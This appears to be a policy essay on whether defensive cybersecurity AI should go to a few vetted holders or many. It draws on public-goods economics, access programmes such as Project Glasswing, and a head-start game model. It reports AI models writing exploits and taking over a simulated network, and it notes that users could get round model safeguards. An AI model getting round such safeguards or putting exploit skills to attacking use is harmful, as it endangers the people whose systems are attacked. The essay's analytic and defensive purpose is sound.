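# Shared and Private Defences: Who Should Hold Defensive AI

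## Shared and private protection, and what it means to hold defensive AI

Defensive AI is an AI system that people use to find and repair weaknesses, detect attacks or develop protective measures. Its most visible use so far is in software security. A user gives a model a program and a short instruction. The model works through the code, guesses where it could fail, tests those guesses and reports the flaws it has confirmed. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US developer Anthropic, also provides a working exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw. Defenders want the exploit as proof that the flaw is real, but attackers can use the same code to break in.

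Because one system can do both jobs, its developer must decide who may run it. A holder is a person or organisation that can run a defensive AI system. Under concentrated holding, a few selected holders have access, as in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which gave chosen companies and maintainers of critical software access to Mythos Preview. Under diffused holding, most people who want to defend themselves have access.

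Who should hold defensive AI depends on how much harm its misuse could do and on whom the defence protects. Suppose an AI finds a flaw in an open-source library (code that anyone may read, reuse and change) and a volunteer repairs it. Every product that uses the library can adopt the repair. This is a shared defence, because it also benefits people who do not hold the AI. If a hospital uses the same AI to watch its own computers for intruders, that is a private defence, which protects only the party that deploys it.

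If every defence were shared, a few competent holders could protect everyone, and there would be little reason to spread a tool that can also be used to attack. But an organisation without the tool would miss out on any private protection it provides. Actual defences are a mixture of shared and private, and economists have terms for classifying them.

### Public, private and club goods

Economists classify goods by whether they are excludable and whether they are rival. A good is excludable if its provider can keep it from people who do not hold or pay for it. A security company's monitoring service is excludable because the company can refuse it to anyone without a subscription. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less of it for others. Specialists' time is rival because a team that spends a week clearing intruders out of one company's network cannot spend that week on another's.

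A public good is neither excludable nor rival. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Economics* lists air quality, national defence and scientific research as the classic cases. The standard example from computer security, given in Rosenzweig's *Cybersecurity and Public Goods*, is information about threats and vulnerabilities, because one company can act on a published warning and others can still use it. A private good is both excludable and rival, and Rosenzweig classes firewalls (filters that block unwanted network traffic) and intrusion-detection systems as private goods. A club good, such as Rosenzweig's example of a secure network, is excludable but not rival, so members can share it without using it up, but outsiders can't use it.

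Some goods are rival but open to all, like fishing grounds. Defence depends on at least one such good, the attention of the volunteers who maintain open-source code. Anyone can send them a bug report, and each report takes time away from the others. According to Anthropic's May 2026 *Project Glasswing* update, some maintainers had asked the company to slow down its reports because they needed more time to write fixes. If defensive AI were more widely held, the same few maintainers would presumably receive more reports.

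These labels are only approximate. Copying a firewall program costs almost nothing, so the program itself is hardly rival, though the staff who run it are scarce. Rosenzweig calls such products rival because their use affects other people, which stretches the word. He is describing something closer to an externality, an effect on someone outside the transaction, and he identifies both positive and negative ones. Securing one's own server makes the network a little safer for others, while a firewall can push an attacker towards a neighbour with weaker protection. A private defence is therefore one meant to benefit its holder, though its side effects may still reach others.

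Threat information is also a public good only once somebody releases it. If a group of banks shares warnings only among its members, those warnings are a club good. Kobayashi, in *An Economic Analysis of the Private and Social Costs*, thinks such groups should guard what they produce. People spend too little on security information when others can use it for free, he reasons, so a collective organisation may have to produce it, and its members will want to keep free riders out. Arce, in *Cybersecurity For Defense Economists* (2022), similarly treats the security of a computer system as a public good for its authorised users and, in effect, a club good for everybody else. Whether a defence is shared therefore depends partly on what it is and partly on what its holder chooses to publish.

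### The tool, its output and the protection

Much confusion about access comes from treating three things as one: the AI system, what its holder makes with it, and the safety a particular user gets.

The tool is excludable as long as its developer runs it on its own or a partner's computers. Anthropic picks the participants in its programme and has set a price for use beyond the free credits of $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) the model reads and $125 per million it writes. The tool is also partly rival, because computing power is scarce. The AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues that frontier models have grown more expensive over time, so the cost of serving one more firm or country is high. A developer could therefore have a reason to limit access even if it didn't fear misuse. But if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone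 with enough hardware can run the system and the developer can't take it back.

Holding defensive AI is also a matter of degree, so "few or many" is shorthand for a range. OpenAI, another US developer, checks the identity of people who want to do high-risk security work with its models and offers its most permissive track by invitation only. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) describes this scheme as a middle ground between a closed model, whose defensive effect depends on one vendor's private decisions, and a broadly available one, which speeds up defenders but also makes attacks easier to try out. In October 2026 Anthropic opened a three-tier programme, to which security teams apply according to their work, and offered qualifying professionals versions with fewer automatic blocks.

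The output is whatever a holder produces with the tool, such as a report of a flaw, a repair, or a rule for spotting an attack. Access to the output is often much harder to restrict than access to the tool. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to find a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library in billions of devices, that would have let an attacker forge the certificates that browsers use to recognise a genuine bank website. The flaw has since been fixed upstream, meaning in the library's original source code, so device makers and other users can adopt the repair without ever having run the model. A commercial vendor's repair reaches its customers, which may be most of the world or a few dozen factories. A repair to code that a company wrote for its own use goes no further than the company.

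So the same afternoon's work with the same tool can produce a shared defence or a private one, depending on whose code the holder examined. Anthropic's May update includes a case that is hard to classify as either. Business customers of a scanning product built on one of Anthropic's publicly available models repaired more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, and Anthropic attributes the speed largely to the customers fixing their own code. Some of that code presumably runs only inside the customers' companies and some goes into products that other people use, but the count of repairs doesn't show how many were of each kind.

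Users often have to act to be protected. After the vendor releases a repair, called a patch, somebody must install it on each machine, and companies usually test it first in case it breaks something. The installation lag is the time between a patch's release and its installation by a given user. This lag matters more because attackers can also read published patches and warnings. Mosk cites earlier research in which attacks on a flaw rose by several orders of magnitude after its disclosure. Anderson describes the last stage in the life of a vulnerability as the exploitation of people who have not applied the patch. He also points out that Linux, an open-source operating system, runs in air conditioners, televisions and cars as well as servers.

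The WannaCry and NotPetya attacks followed this pattern. The attackers used a stolen Windows exploit, and Arce notes that the programs spread among machines that lacked the patch for it. Anyone with a licensed copy of Windows could have the patch, but it protected only the machines on which it was installed. Mosk makes the same distinction about his own results, which show when a vendor fixed a flaw but not whether or when users installed the fix.

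Some shared defences protect users without requiring them to install anything. When a company repairs software that runs on its own servers, every customer has the repaired version the next time they log in. For these services, producing a fix is nearly the same as protecting users, so the case for leaving the work to a few holders of defensive AI is simplest here.

### Best shot, weakest link and total effort

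When several parties contribute to a common defence, its strength depends on how their efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished the main patterns in 1983, and Varian applied them to computer systems in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. He models the probability that a system works as a function of combined effort, and his three cases differ only in how two people's efforts, x₁ and x₂, combine.

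- **Best shot**, max(x₁, x₂): safety depends on the single best effort. Hirshleifer's example is a city under missile attack, which one successful interception saves. In software, one person who finds and reports a flaw is enough, and a second finder adds nothing.
- **Weakest link**, min(x₁, x₂): safety depends on the poorest effort. On Hirshleifer's imaginary island each family maintains a stretch of the flood wall, and the sea comes in at the laziest family's stretch. A company network can work like this when one unpatched machine lets an intruder in.
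- **Total effort**, x₁ + x₂: safety depends on the sum. Varian pictures a city wall whose strength reflects the work of all its builders. Anderson's software example is testing, where more people looking tends to mean more flaws found.

One repair can involve all three patterns. Searching a large body of code is closer to total effort, finding any particular flaw in it is best shot, and getting the patch onto every machine in an organisation is often weakest link. The patterns also affect who has an incentive to contribute. In deciding how many should hold defensive AI, they are mainly useful for checking the assumption that a few holders can do the work for everyone. That is true only where the work is near enough to best shot, or where those few can supply most of the total effort themselves.

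### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose 1,000 organisations each expect 10 intrusions a year, or 10,000 in total. Six of each organisation's 10 come through code that they all share, and four through the organisation's own weaknesses, such as a badly configured server. Suppose also that the AI halves the number of intrusions of whichever kind its holder uses it against.

If 20 holders use the tool to fix the shared code and every user installs the fixes, intrusions through shared code fall from 6,000 to 3,000 a year. The 20 holders also halve their own private weaknesses, which prevents 40 of the 4,000 intrusions through private weaknesses. The total is then 6,960. If all 1,000 hold the tool, intrusions through shared code stay at 3,000, because the 20 had already fixed that code. Intrusions through private weaknesses fall to 2,000, so the total is 5,000. Wider holding therefore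 prevents another 1,960 intrusions a year, all through private defence.

Wider holding therefore reduces total intrusions only if the misuse it adds causes fewer than 1,960 a year. That is an average of two for each of the 980 new holders, but misuse is unlikely to be spread evenly. If 10 of the new holders were criminals, or lost their access to criminals, 196 intrusions a year through each one's access would cancel the gain.

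If two intrusions instead come through shared code and eight through the organisation's own weaknesses, the total is 8,920 with 20 holders and still 5,000 with 1,000 holders, so the gain doubles to 3,920. Society could then tolerate twice as much added misuse, even though the AI and its dangers are unchanged.

The final case uses the first mix again, but only 60% of users install the fixes. Twenty holders then reduce the total only to 8,160.

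| Intrusions per organisation | Users who install | 20 holders | 1,000 holders | Extra gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 shared, 4 own | 100% | 6,960 | 5,000 | 1,960 |
| 2 shared, 8 own | 100% | 8,920 | 5,000 | 3,920 |
| 6 shared, 4 own | 60% | 8,160 | 6,200 | 1,960 |

The last row is a little surprising. Poor installation makes concentrated holding look much worse, but it does not by itself strengthen the case for diffusion, because the people who fail to install a patch fail in both columns. The algebra makes the reason plain. With N organisations, h holders, s shared and p private intrusions each, a cut of a (here one half) and a share u of users who install, the yearly total is

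N·s·(1 − a·u) + N·p − h·a·p

and the gain from raising the number of holders from h to N is a·p·(N − h). Neither s nor u appears in it. Installation would matter to the comparison if holding the tool made people install faster, say because the AI tested patches for them. If it brought all users up to date, the gain in the last row would rise from 1,960 to 3,160. Then again, automatic updates might win the same 1,200 intrusions without handing anybody a tool that can attack.

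The example's simplifications make its estimate too low in some ways and too high in others. It treats the repair of shared code as best shot, so that 20 holders find everything that 1,000 would. If the search is closer to total effort, wider holding would also improve the shared code, and the estimated gain is too low. The example also ignores displacement, the shift of attacks from protected targets to unprotected ones, and assumes that a small firm benefits as much from the tool as a large one. An article in Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, argues that defenders also need talent, funding and institutional capacity to use their access. To the extent that they lack these, the figure of 1,960 is too high.

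It also counts every intrusion equally, whether the victim is a corner shop or a power grid, which is probably its most serious simplification. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a formal welfare model of the decision to publish a model's weights, has separate terms for broad benefit, opportunistic misuse, the reach of defence and a one-time irreversible loss. Users of the model must supply their own value for how bad a catastrophe would be. Someone who gives heavy weight to one disastrous attack will want a much larger margin than 1,960 ordinary intrusions before favouring wide access.

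People who favour a few trusted holders expect most of the benefit to come through shared code, which a few capable teams can repair for everyone, and they see little reason to accept more misuse to gain the rest. People who favour many holders expect most intrusions to come through weaknesses that only the affected organisation can deal with, so reserving a tool for a few would leave most organisations nearly as exposed as before. A third position would set access by the kind of defence. It would limit the most dangerous tools to a few holders who repair shared code, and spread tools that help an organisation guard its own systems as widely as possible.

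## The case for a few holders: their fixes protect everyone

The argument for concentrated holding is short enough to set out in full:

1. Much of the world runs the same code.
2. A fix to that code serves everyone who uses it.
3. A few capable searchers are enough to find the flaws.
4. The tool that finds them would also help attackers.
5. So the tool should go first to the people who maintain the shared code.

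The world shares a lot of code. Most servers run Linux, and a great many programs use the open-source library FFmpeg to encode and play video. OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, runs firewalls. By April 2026 Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to find flaws in all three.

The OpenBSD flaw shows how one fix can protect every user. The flaw was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, said that the maintainers had patched this and similar bugs "so that anyone who runs the software is no longer vulnerable". The software developer Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, tracked down the repair, a short extra check that the maintainers had added in March among lines 25 to 27 years old.

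Carlini's remark holds only if somebody has patched the flaw and people have installed the patch. By November 2026, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck had counted only 217 public fixes in Anthropic's register of its findings, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

The claim that a few searchers are enough treats the search as a best-shot problem, where the result depends on the most capable searcher. The FFmpeg flaw supports this view. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the flaw, so a lot of ordinary effort had not made up for the lack of one good searcher. Searching all the world's shared code is still closer to a total-effort problem, where the result depends on everyone's combined work. But Anthropic says that the bottleneck has moved to verifying,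 disclosing and patching what its models find. If so, more searchers would add little, though more maintainers using the model to write patches might help a lot.

Anthropic tested Mythos Preview and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, on flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic also found that a Mythos model needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in Windows, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. The second result matters more here because an attacker with such a tool can turn each published fix into an attack on everyone who hasn't installed it yet. Spreading the tool therefore makes delays in installing fixes more dangerous.

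### Project Glasswing

Anthropic put this reasoning into practice on 7 April 2026. Its launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, the hardware and network companies Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. All of them could scan open-source code as well as their own.

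Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million in cash to open-source security organisations. Of the cash, $2.5 million went to two security projects through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. The ratio of credits to cash is a little odd if maintainers' time is the scarce resource, since credits pay for more searching and cash can pay people to deal with the results.

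Anthropic gave two reasons for restricting access to the model. It expected other developers, including some who might not deploy them safely, to reach similar capabilities soon, and it wanted defenders to use the time before then. It also had no safeguards good enough to detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. Willison, who was not a partner and so had no access, thought the extra time for trusted teams made the restriction a reasonable trade-off, though he noted that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create excitement about it.

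In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to about 200. The new members came from power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, and many were vendors whose code other organisations rely on. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic. The company estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

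This criterion is broader than the argument about shared code. A water company's repair to the code that runs its own pumps is a private defence, even though millions of people depend on it. So Glasswing has always served both to share fixes and to protect the most important private systems. Only the sharing of fixes explains why the rest of the world can do without the tool.

Anthropic argues for a particular order of access, and doesn't claim that the rest of the world can do without the tool for long. In the same announcement, the company predicts that many other companies will have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. People who want the tool to stay with a few holders permanently need further arguments.

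### Access since June 2026

On 9 June, sooner than the April announcement suggested, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and told Fortune (2026) that it now had more confidence in its guardrails. When a user asks Fable 5 for help in a high-risk area such as cybersecurity, the system blocks the answer and in most cases passes the question to a less powerful model. Glasswing members received Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic described as the same underlying model with safeguards lifted in some areas. Since then, Glasswing members' access has differed from the public's mainly in which requests the system refuses.

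The arrangement broke down almost immediately. The US government issued an export control directive, and on 12 June Anthropic suspended access to both models, including for "all Glasswing partners", according to Red Hot Cyber. Anthropic later restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations with the government's approval.

In August Anthropic began sharing the model's output with people who cannot run it directly. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that a malicious user can try to steer a model through direct access, but has much less scope to do so if a product returns only a patch or an alert. Business customers can now have Mythos 5 scan their code and suggest repairs, which a person must approve. This extends the benefit to private code without widening direct access to the tool. The approach relies on customers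 scanning only code they own, because a list of flaws in a popular library would be useful to an attacker.

In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes the program's three tiers. The table also gives Anthropic's results from a test in which Claude Opus 5.5, a publicly available model, attempted multistage cyber operations 50 times under each setting.

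| Access | Who can get it | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| No verification | Any user | 0 of 50 |
| Defense | Security teams protecting their own systems, open-source maintainers, some individual researchers | 4 of 50 |
| Red Team | Organisations that carry out authorised test attacks | 34 of 50 |
| Specialized | A small group testing systems such as power grids and flight software, vetted with the US government | No result given |

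Anthropic expects many companies to qualify for the Defense tier and aims to answer applications within days. The tier's low score is intended, because the test measures skill at attacking, which people investigating an intrusion or checking a suspected flaw mostly don't need.

By late November 2026 anyone with a paid plan could use Fable 5.2, while only vetted organisations could use its unrestricted twin, Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores on the same kind of multistage test of 76.3% for Mythos 5.2, 61.7% for the earlier Mythos 5.1, and 67.6% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. So the public already uses a model that, without its safeguards, is better at attacking than one Anthropic had restricted to vetted organisations. Only the safeguards limit that skill to a few holders, and if users learn to get round them, many people will hold it without anybody having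 decided that they should.

### Why a head start matters more than a better tool

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) tries to work out how much defenders gain from getting a new model early. It considers a developer that chooses how many weeks the model should be available to the defender alone. If the developer chooses zero weeks, both sides get the model at the same time. Under an embargo, neither side gets it and both keep the previous generation.

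The defender and the attacker race over the same flaws. Once they find a flaw, the attacker must write an exploit, while the defender must write, test and ship a patch. Users then install the patch gradually, and the researchers use industry data to put full coverage at about nine weeks. The attacker can also work backwards from a shipped patch to an exploit.

In any week, a side's attempt at a step succeeds with some probability κ, which depends on the model it holds. A step therefore takes 1/κ weeks on average, and a sequence of steps takes

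1/κ₁ + 1/κ₂ + … weeks.

For Mythos Preview the estimated weekly probabilities are 0.31 for finding a flaw, 0.26 for writing an exploit, 0.31 for writing a patch and 0.37 for testing it. For Opus 4.6 they are 0.22, 0.14, 0.24 and 0.29. Shipping a tested patch takes one more week. For a single flaw, and leaving aside exploits copied from patches, the formula gives these averages:

| Who holds what | Attacker has an exploit | Defender ships a patch |
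|---|---|---|
| Both hold Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both hold Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defender holds Mythos Preview, attacker holds Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

When both sides move to the better model, both get faster, but the attacker's lead doubles from about a week and a half to three weeks, because the defender has more steps to complete and no AI speeds up the installation. If only the defender moves, the patch ships first. This is why the researchers say that defenders' welfare depends on the gap in capability between the two sides, not on the overall level of capability.

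The full game has two flaws and lasts 48 weeks. One unit of loss is a week of attacks on a flaw that nobody has patched. When both sides use the same model, the defender's loss is nearly the same with GPT-4o (13.79), an OpenAI model from 2024, as with Mythos Preview (13.22), but the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34. Delaying the attacker's access to Mythos Preview by 24 weeks, the best window, reduces the loss by 3.48 and the attack frequency to 0.27.

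The weekly probabilities are estimates from GPT-5.1, which the researchers had play five security experts, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Each simulated expert read the same benchmark results and estimated the chance that a model would complete each step in a week. To test the result, the researchers drew 150 sets of probabilities for each of four model upgrades, based on how far the five had disagreed. A timed early release came out best in 80% to 95% of draws, and most often for the upgrade from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

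The draws behind that percentage reflect disagreement among five roles played by one language model, so an error that all five shared would not show up in them. The size of the lead also depends heavily on the estimates. With the probabilities given for GPT-4o, the same formula gives about 35 weeks for the defender to ship a patch and about 39 for the attacker to finish an exploit, so a longer list of steps does not by itself make the defender slower. The researchers also had no public data on what delay costs a developer, and they chose a value within the range where the best window is neither zero nor the whole period.

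The direction of the result is more reliable than its size, though partly because of how the game is set up. Delay slows the attacker and doesn't hurt the defender, so early release can be the worse choice only if the developer finds waiting too expensive. The researchers claim to have identified a good strategy, not an exact number of weeks.

The game also has only one defender, who stands for everybody, so it cannot represent a small hospital left outside the programme with last year's model. That is acceptable for shared code, which anyone with the tool can repair for the hospital too, but it leaves out private weaknesses. The whole gain comes from keeping the model away from the attacker, so if a developer could tell attackers from defenders perfectly, the best policy in this game would be to give every defender the model on the first day. Early access goes to a few because vetting is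 slow and imperfect, so better vetting would justify many more holders.

### Scarce computing power

Even if nobody ever misused the tool, there would be some reason to start with a few holders. Everyone who uses Linux can benefit from the same repair, but the computing time used to find the flaw is unavailable for other work. In the illustration with 1,000 organisations, 20 holders prevented 3,000 intrusions a year by repairing shared code, or 150 each, while a holder that used the tool on its own systems prevented two. If a developer can serve only 20 users, it should pick those that will repair shared code.

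Anthropic's $100 million in credits would come to about $2 million each if divided among the first 50 or so organisations. It would come to $500 each if divided among 200,000, a low reading of "hundreds of thousands". At the original price, $500 is enough for 20 million input tokens, with nothing left for output.

In spring 2026 the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give roughly 70 more companies access to Mythos, for a total of about 120. It objected on grounds of both computing power and security, The Next Web reported in *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials including David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, believed that Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Anthropic's spokesperson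 replied that "Compute is not a constraint", as quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), and a month later the company admitted 150 companies.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether capacity was ever the real limit, but falling prices suggest that it is becoming less of one. Mythos 5.2 starts at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, about a third of what Mythos Preview cost. A company may cut prices for commercial reasons even if its costs have not fallen, but this is a large drop for about seven months. Scarce capacity is also a reason to give the maintainers of shared code access first, not to exclude everyone else afterwards. Once the shared code is in good order, spare capacity does more good in the hands of organisations with weaknesses of their own.

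### If attacks are cheap and catastrophic

Some people think access should never widen. The forum post *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* starts from the expectation that advanced AI could make extremely destructive weapons cheap and that the cost of training such AI will keep falling. Some of these weapons would be offence-dominant, meaning that attacking with them is far cheaper than defending against them. For example, an attacker could release two pandemics at once, while a defender would have to prepare for every combination. Deterrence works between two governments but breaks down as the number of armed parties grows. The post concludes that a central authority has to obtain the technology first and keep others from getting it, and that handing out AI widely for defence would favour attackers. The argument would hold even if there were only one such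 weapon and defence had the advantage everywhere else.

The author accepts that this would concentrate power to an extreme degree, probably in the US and Chinese governments, but thinks most people might still live well, because AI would make goods so abundant that a few mildly generous rulers could support everyone while giving up little themselves.

A commenter on the post disputes that last step, writing that people with power also enjoy dominating others, often more than they enjoy being kind. The commenter argues that ordinary people gained political rights because firearms let a peasant kill a knight, and concludes that the ability of the weak to harm the strong is worth preserving and that cheap offensive weapons are a good thing. The commenter also doubts that a small group could ever defeat a great power rather than just hurt it.

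The commenter argues persuasively that the rulers' generosity is too unreliable for everybody's welfare to depend on. The argument from firearms is weaker, because a gun can be aimed, while an engineered pandemic would kill the peasants along with the knights. A threat that falls mainly on one's own neighbours gives little leverage over a government.

Software does not fit the post's premise well either. Its author names cryptography as a field where defence wins, and once everyone has patched a flaw, the attacker must find another. Defenders can therefore gain ground with a head start, as they do in the game that Landolt and colleagues describe. Where attack really is dominant, a head start helps very little because there is no fix to distribute. A few holders might still be the least bad choice there, but only because they keep a weapon scarce, and everyone else would get no fixes in return.

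## The case for many holders: much protection stays with its owner

Even if a few trusted teams repaired the code that everyone shares, and a hospital installed every repair, an intruder could still get in through a server that a contractor set up badly, or with a password that a nurse typed into a fake login page. Repairs to shared code fix neither weakness, and the case for letting many holders have defensive AI rests on weaknesses like these.

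A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, shows how easily such weaknesses arise. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with the US security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, although AISI had planted no route in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a mistaken router setting let the models make connections that appeared to come from inside the network, so they didn't have to break into the outer machines first. The setting was specific to that network, so no vendor could have issued a patch for it.

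### How an organisation protects its own systems

Endpoint protection is a program that runs on each laptop and server. It records which other programs start, which files they change and which addresses they contact. When the pattern resembles an attack, it alerts the security staff or cuts the machine off from the network. The program protects only the machine it runs on, and it still needs somebody with local knowledge to interpret what it detects, because software that copies thousands of files at 2 a.m. may be a thief's or the nightly backup.

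Network monitoring combines records from many machines so that analysts can spot patterns no single machine would reveal, such as one account logging in from two countries within an hour. It matters most just after somebody publishes a flaw, when a security team searches its organisation's own logs for signs that anyone has already used the flaw to attack the organisation. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes how a model can help analysts connect these signals, draft rules for detecting the attack and review the settings that block it until a patch is ready.

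Organisations also repair their own code and settings. OpenAI's scanning product, Codex Security, works out how somebody might attack a codebase, explores the likely routes, tests suspected flaws in an isolated environment and proposes patches for a person to review. To scan a bank's own payment software, the product needs source code that the bank has good reason to keep secret, and the repairs protect only the bank and its customers.

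Incident response begins when the other defences have failed. Staff work out how the intruder got in and which accounts the intruder controls. They isolate the affected machines, close the route and restore data from backups, and they try to keep essential services running meanwhile. In December 2026 Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, urged organisations to know which systems they have connected and who owns them, to deal with flaws within hours rather than days, and to practise their response, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported. Specialist responders can run short. After a wave of critical flaws became public in October 2026, the Wall Street Journal found them strained, according to Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*

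Zero Energy had automated endpoint protection, but no security team watched the network or responded to the attack. Haigh said the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable team. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra, the faster model, took 15.4 hours, which is a long time to go unnoticed on a well-watched network. AISI thinks a bigger budget or a human helper could improve on the results, so defenders may have a smaller margin than this suggests. Still, the test left out the defences that an organisation has to provide for itself, and they might have changed the outcome.

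### What an outside holder can do

Outsiders already do a good deal of this work. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), 48% of UK businesses have an external security provider. A corner shop can therefore benefit from a powerful model without running it, but its supplier needs the model, login rights on the shop's systems and some idea of what is normal there.

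A few holders could not cover everyone this way. About 612,000 UK businesses noticed a breach or attack in the year before the survey. If the 200 or so members of Project Glasswing dropped all their other work, each would have to look after about 3,000 affected businesses in the UK alone.

Some defensive work does help more than one client. A security company can write one rule that blocks a newly published attack and send it to all its customers, which makes the rule a club good. OpenAI is working with Cisco and other suppliers partly because these suppliers can deploy such protections across the internet. But the rule won't protect a vulnerable server that a customer has forgotten it owns.

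Searching for flaws can also cost each firm more on a private system than on a shared one. Willison (2026) quotes the writer Drew Breunig, who argued from an earlier AISI test that hardening a system now means spending more to find its flaws than attackers spend to exploit them. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run against Zero Energy cost $168. If an attacker spent that much on a library that 1,000 firms share, the firms could match it for about 17 cents each, but each firm would have to pay the full $168 to match the same spending on its own network. Even $168 is cheap, and most firms would spend more on the staff who set up the search and act on its results.

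### Four versions of the argument

The R Street Institute, a US think tank that favours free markets, objects to anybody choosing who gets the tool. It argues that tiered access fails to keep capable models from attackers while denying them to defenders who were "not lucky enough to be selected". In its main example, a bank and an attacker have the same AI, but the bank has the advantage because it can scan its own source code and fix what it finds before the attacker gets in. R Street also complains that early access has gone mostly to large, well-known companies. It adds that if governments picked the winners, developers would spend money on lawyers and lobbyists that could have gone into better models.

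The bank example is persuasive where the attacker can't see the code. It is much weaker for the open-source parts of the bank's software, which both sides can search. R Street's other example, the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, fits its case badly because Anthropic found the flaw when few others had the model, and every OpenBSD user could get the fix.

OpenAI wants wide access but checks who is asking. It launched its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 and extended it in April to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) calls it neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The company prefers identity checks and other objective criteria, which it hopes to automate over time.

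In May, OpenAI illustrated how its access levels differed with a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Ordinary users who asked GPT-5.5 for a working exploit got a refusal or an offer of safer help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. Verified defenders got the exploit so they could check that a repair worked. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber would run the exploit against a live website, and OpenAI offered that model as a limited preview to specialists such as authorised testers.

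OpenAI still decides a good deal centrally, because it writes the criteria and keeps the most permissive version for a few users. In its cybersecurity action plan, it ranks users by trust, need and defensive effect, from people hardening their own code to organisations that can protect others at scale. The top of that ranking favours shared defence, much as Anthropic's does. Since Anthropic opened its verification programme to applicants in October, the two companies have differed more in stated principles than in practice.

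Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, worries less about which firms get protection than about who ends up in charge. He calls his position d/acc, for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". Buterin (2025) defines it in *d/acc* as building technologies that favour defence over attack without handing more power to central authorities. He argues that the two aims support each other because free and decentralised societies do best where defence is easy, while people fight until the strongest rules where it is hard.

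He distrusts a central protector for two reasons. First, he thinks the centre is often a source of danger itself. For example, he suspects that government-funded research may have started the Covid pandemic, and he blames the World Health Organization for taking years to acknowledge that the virus is airborne. Second, he thinks a defence should work without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge".

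Buterin does not advocate releasing everything, though. He criticises people who want decentralised AI but neglect defence, since a world that favours attackers invites either catastrophe or a self-appointed protector who never gives up power. He would hold users legally liable for harm, and perhaps also the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks while causing a catastrophe, which would give every organisation a reason to secure its own machines. If liability proved too weak, he would back hardware controls that could cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. A few international bodies would have to approve these controls, so he too accepts a central authority, but one that can only stop everybody at once and can't choose who may continue.

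Advocates of open models go furthest, because they want developers to publish the weights. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive and the best-known advocate, argued in the Wall Street Journal for a "balance of power as the foundation of safety", according to David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute in Open Forum's *Balance of terror*. Open models also have a practical advantage for private defence, because a hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patient records or security logs to anybody. A hospital using an open model would also have kept its tool in June 2026, when a US government directive led Anthropic to suspend its two strongest models for every customer.

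### The gap between large and small organisations

The UK survey is the clearest official evidence of who can protect themselves. Interviewers questioned 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025. Micro businesses have fewer than 10 employees, small ones 10 to 49, medium ones 50 to 249 and large ones 250 or more.

| Share of businesses | Micro | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
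| Trained staff in security in the past year | 14% | 33% | 54% | 84% |
| Have a formal security policy | 31% | 52% | 75% | 89% |
| Have a continuity plan that covers cyber security | 29% | 44% | 73% | 85% |
| Have an external security provider | 44% | 64% | 70% | 42% |
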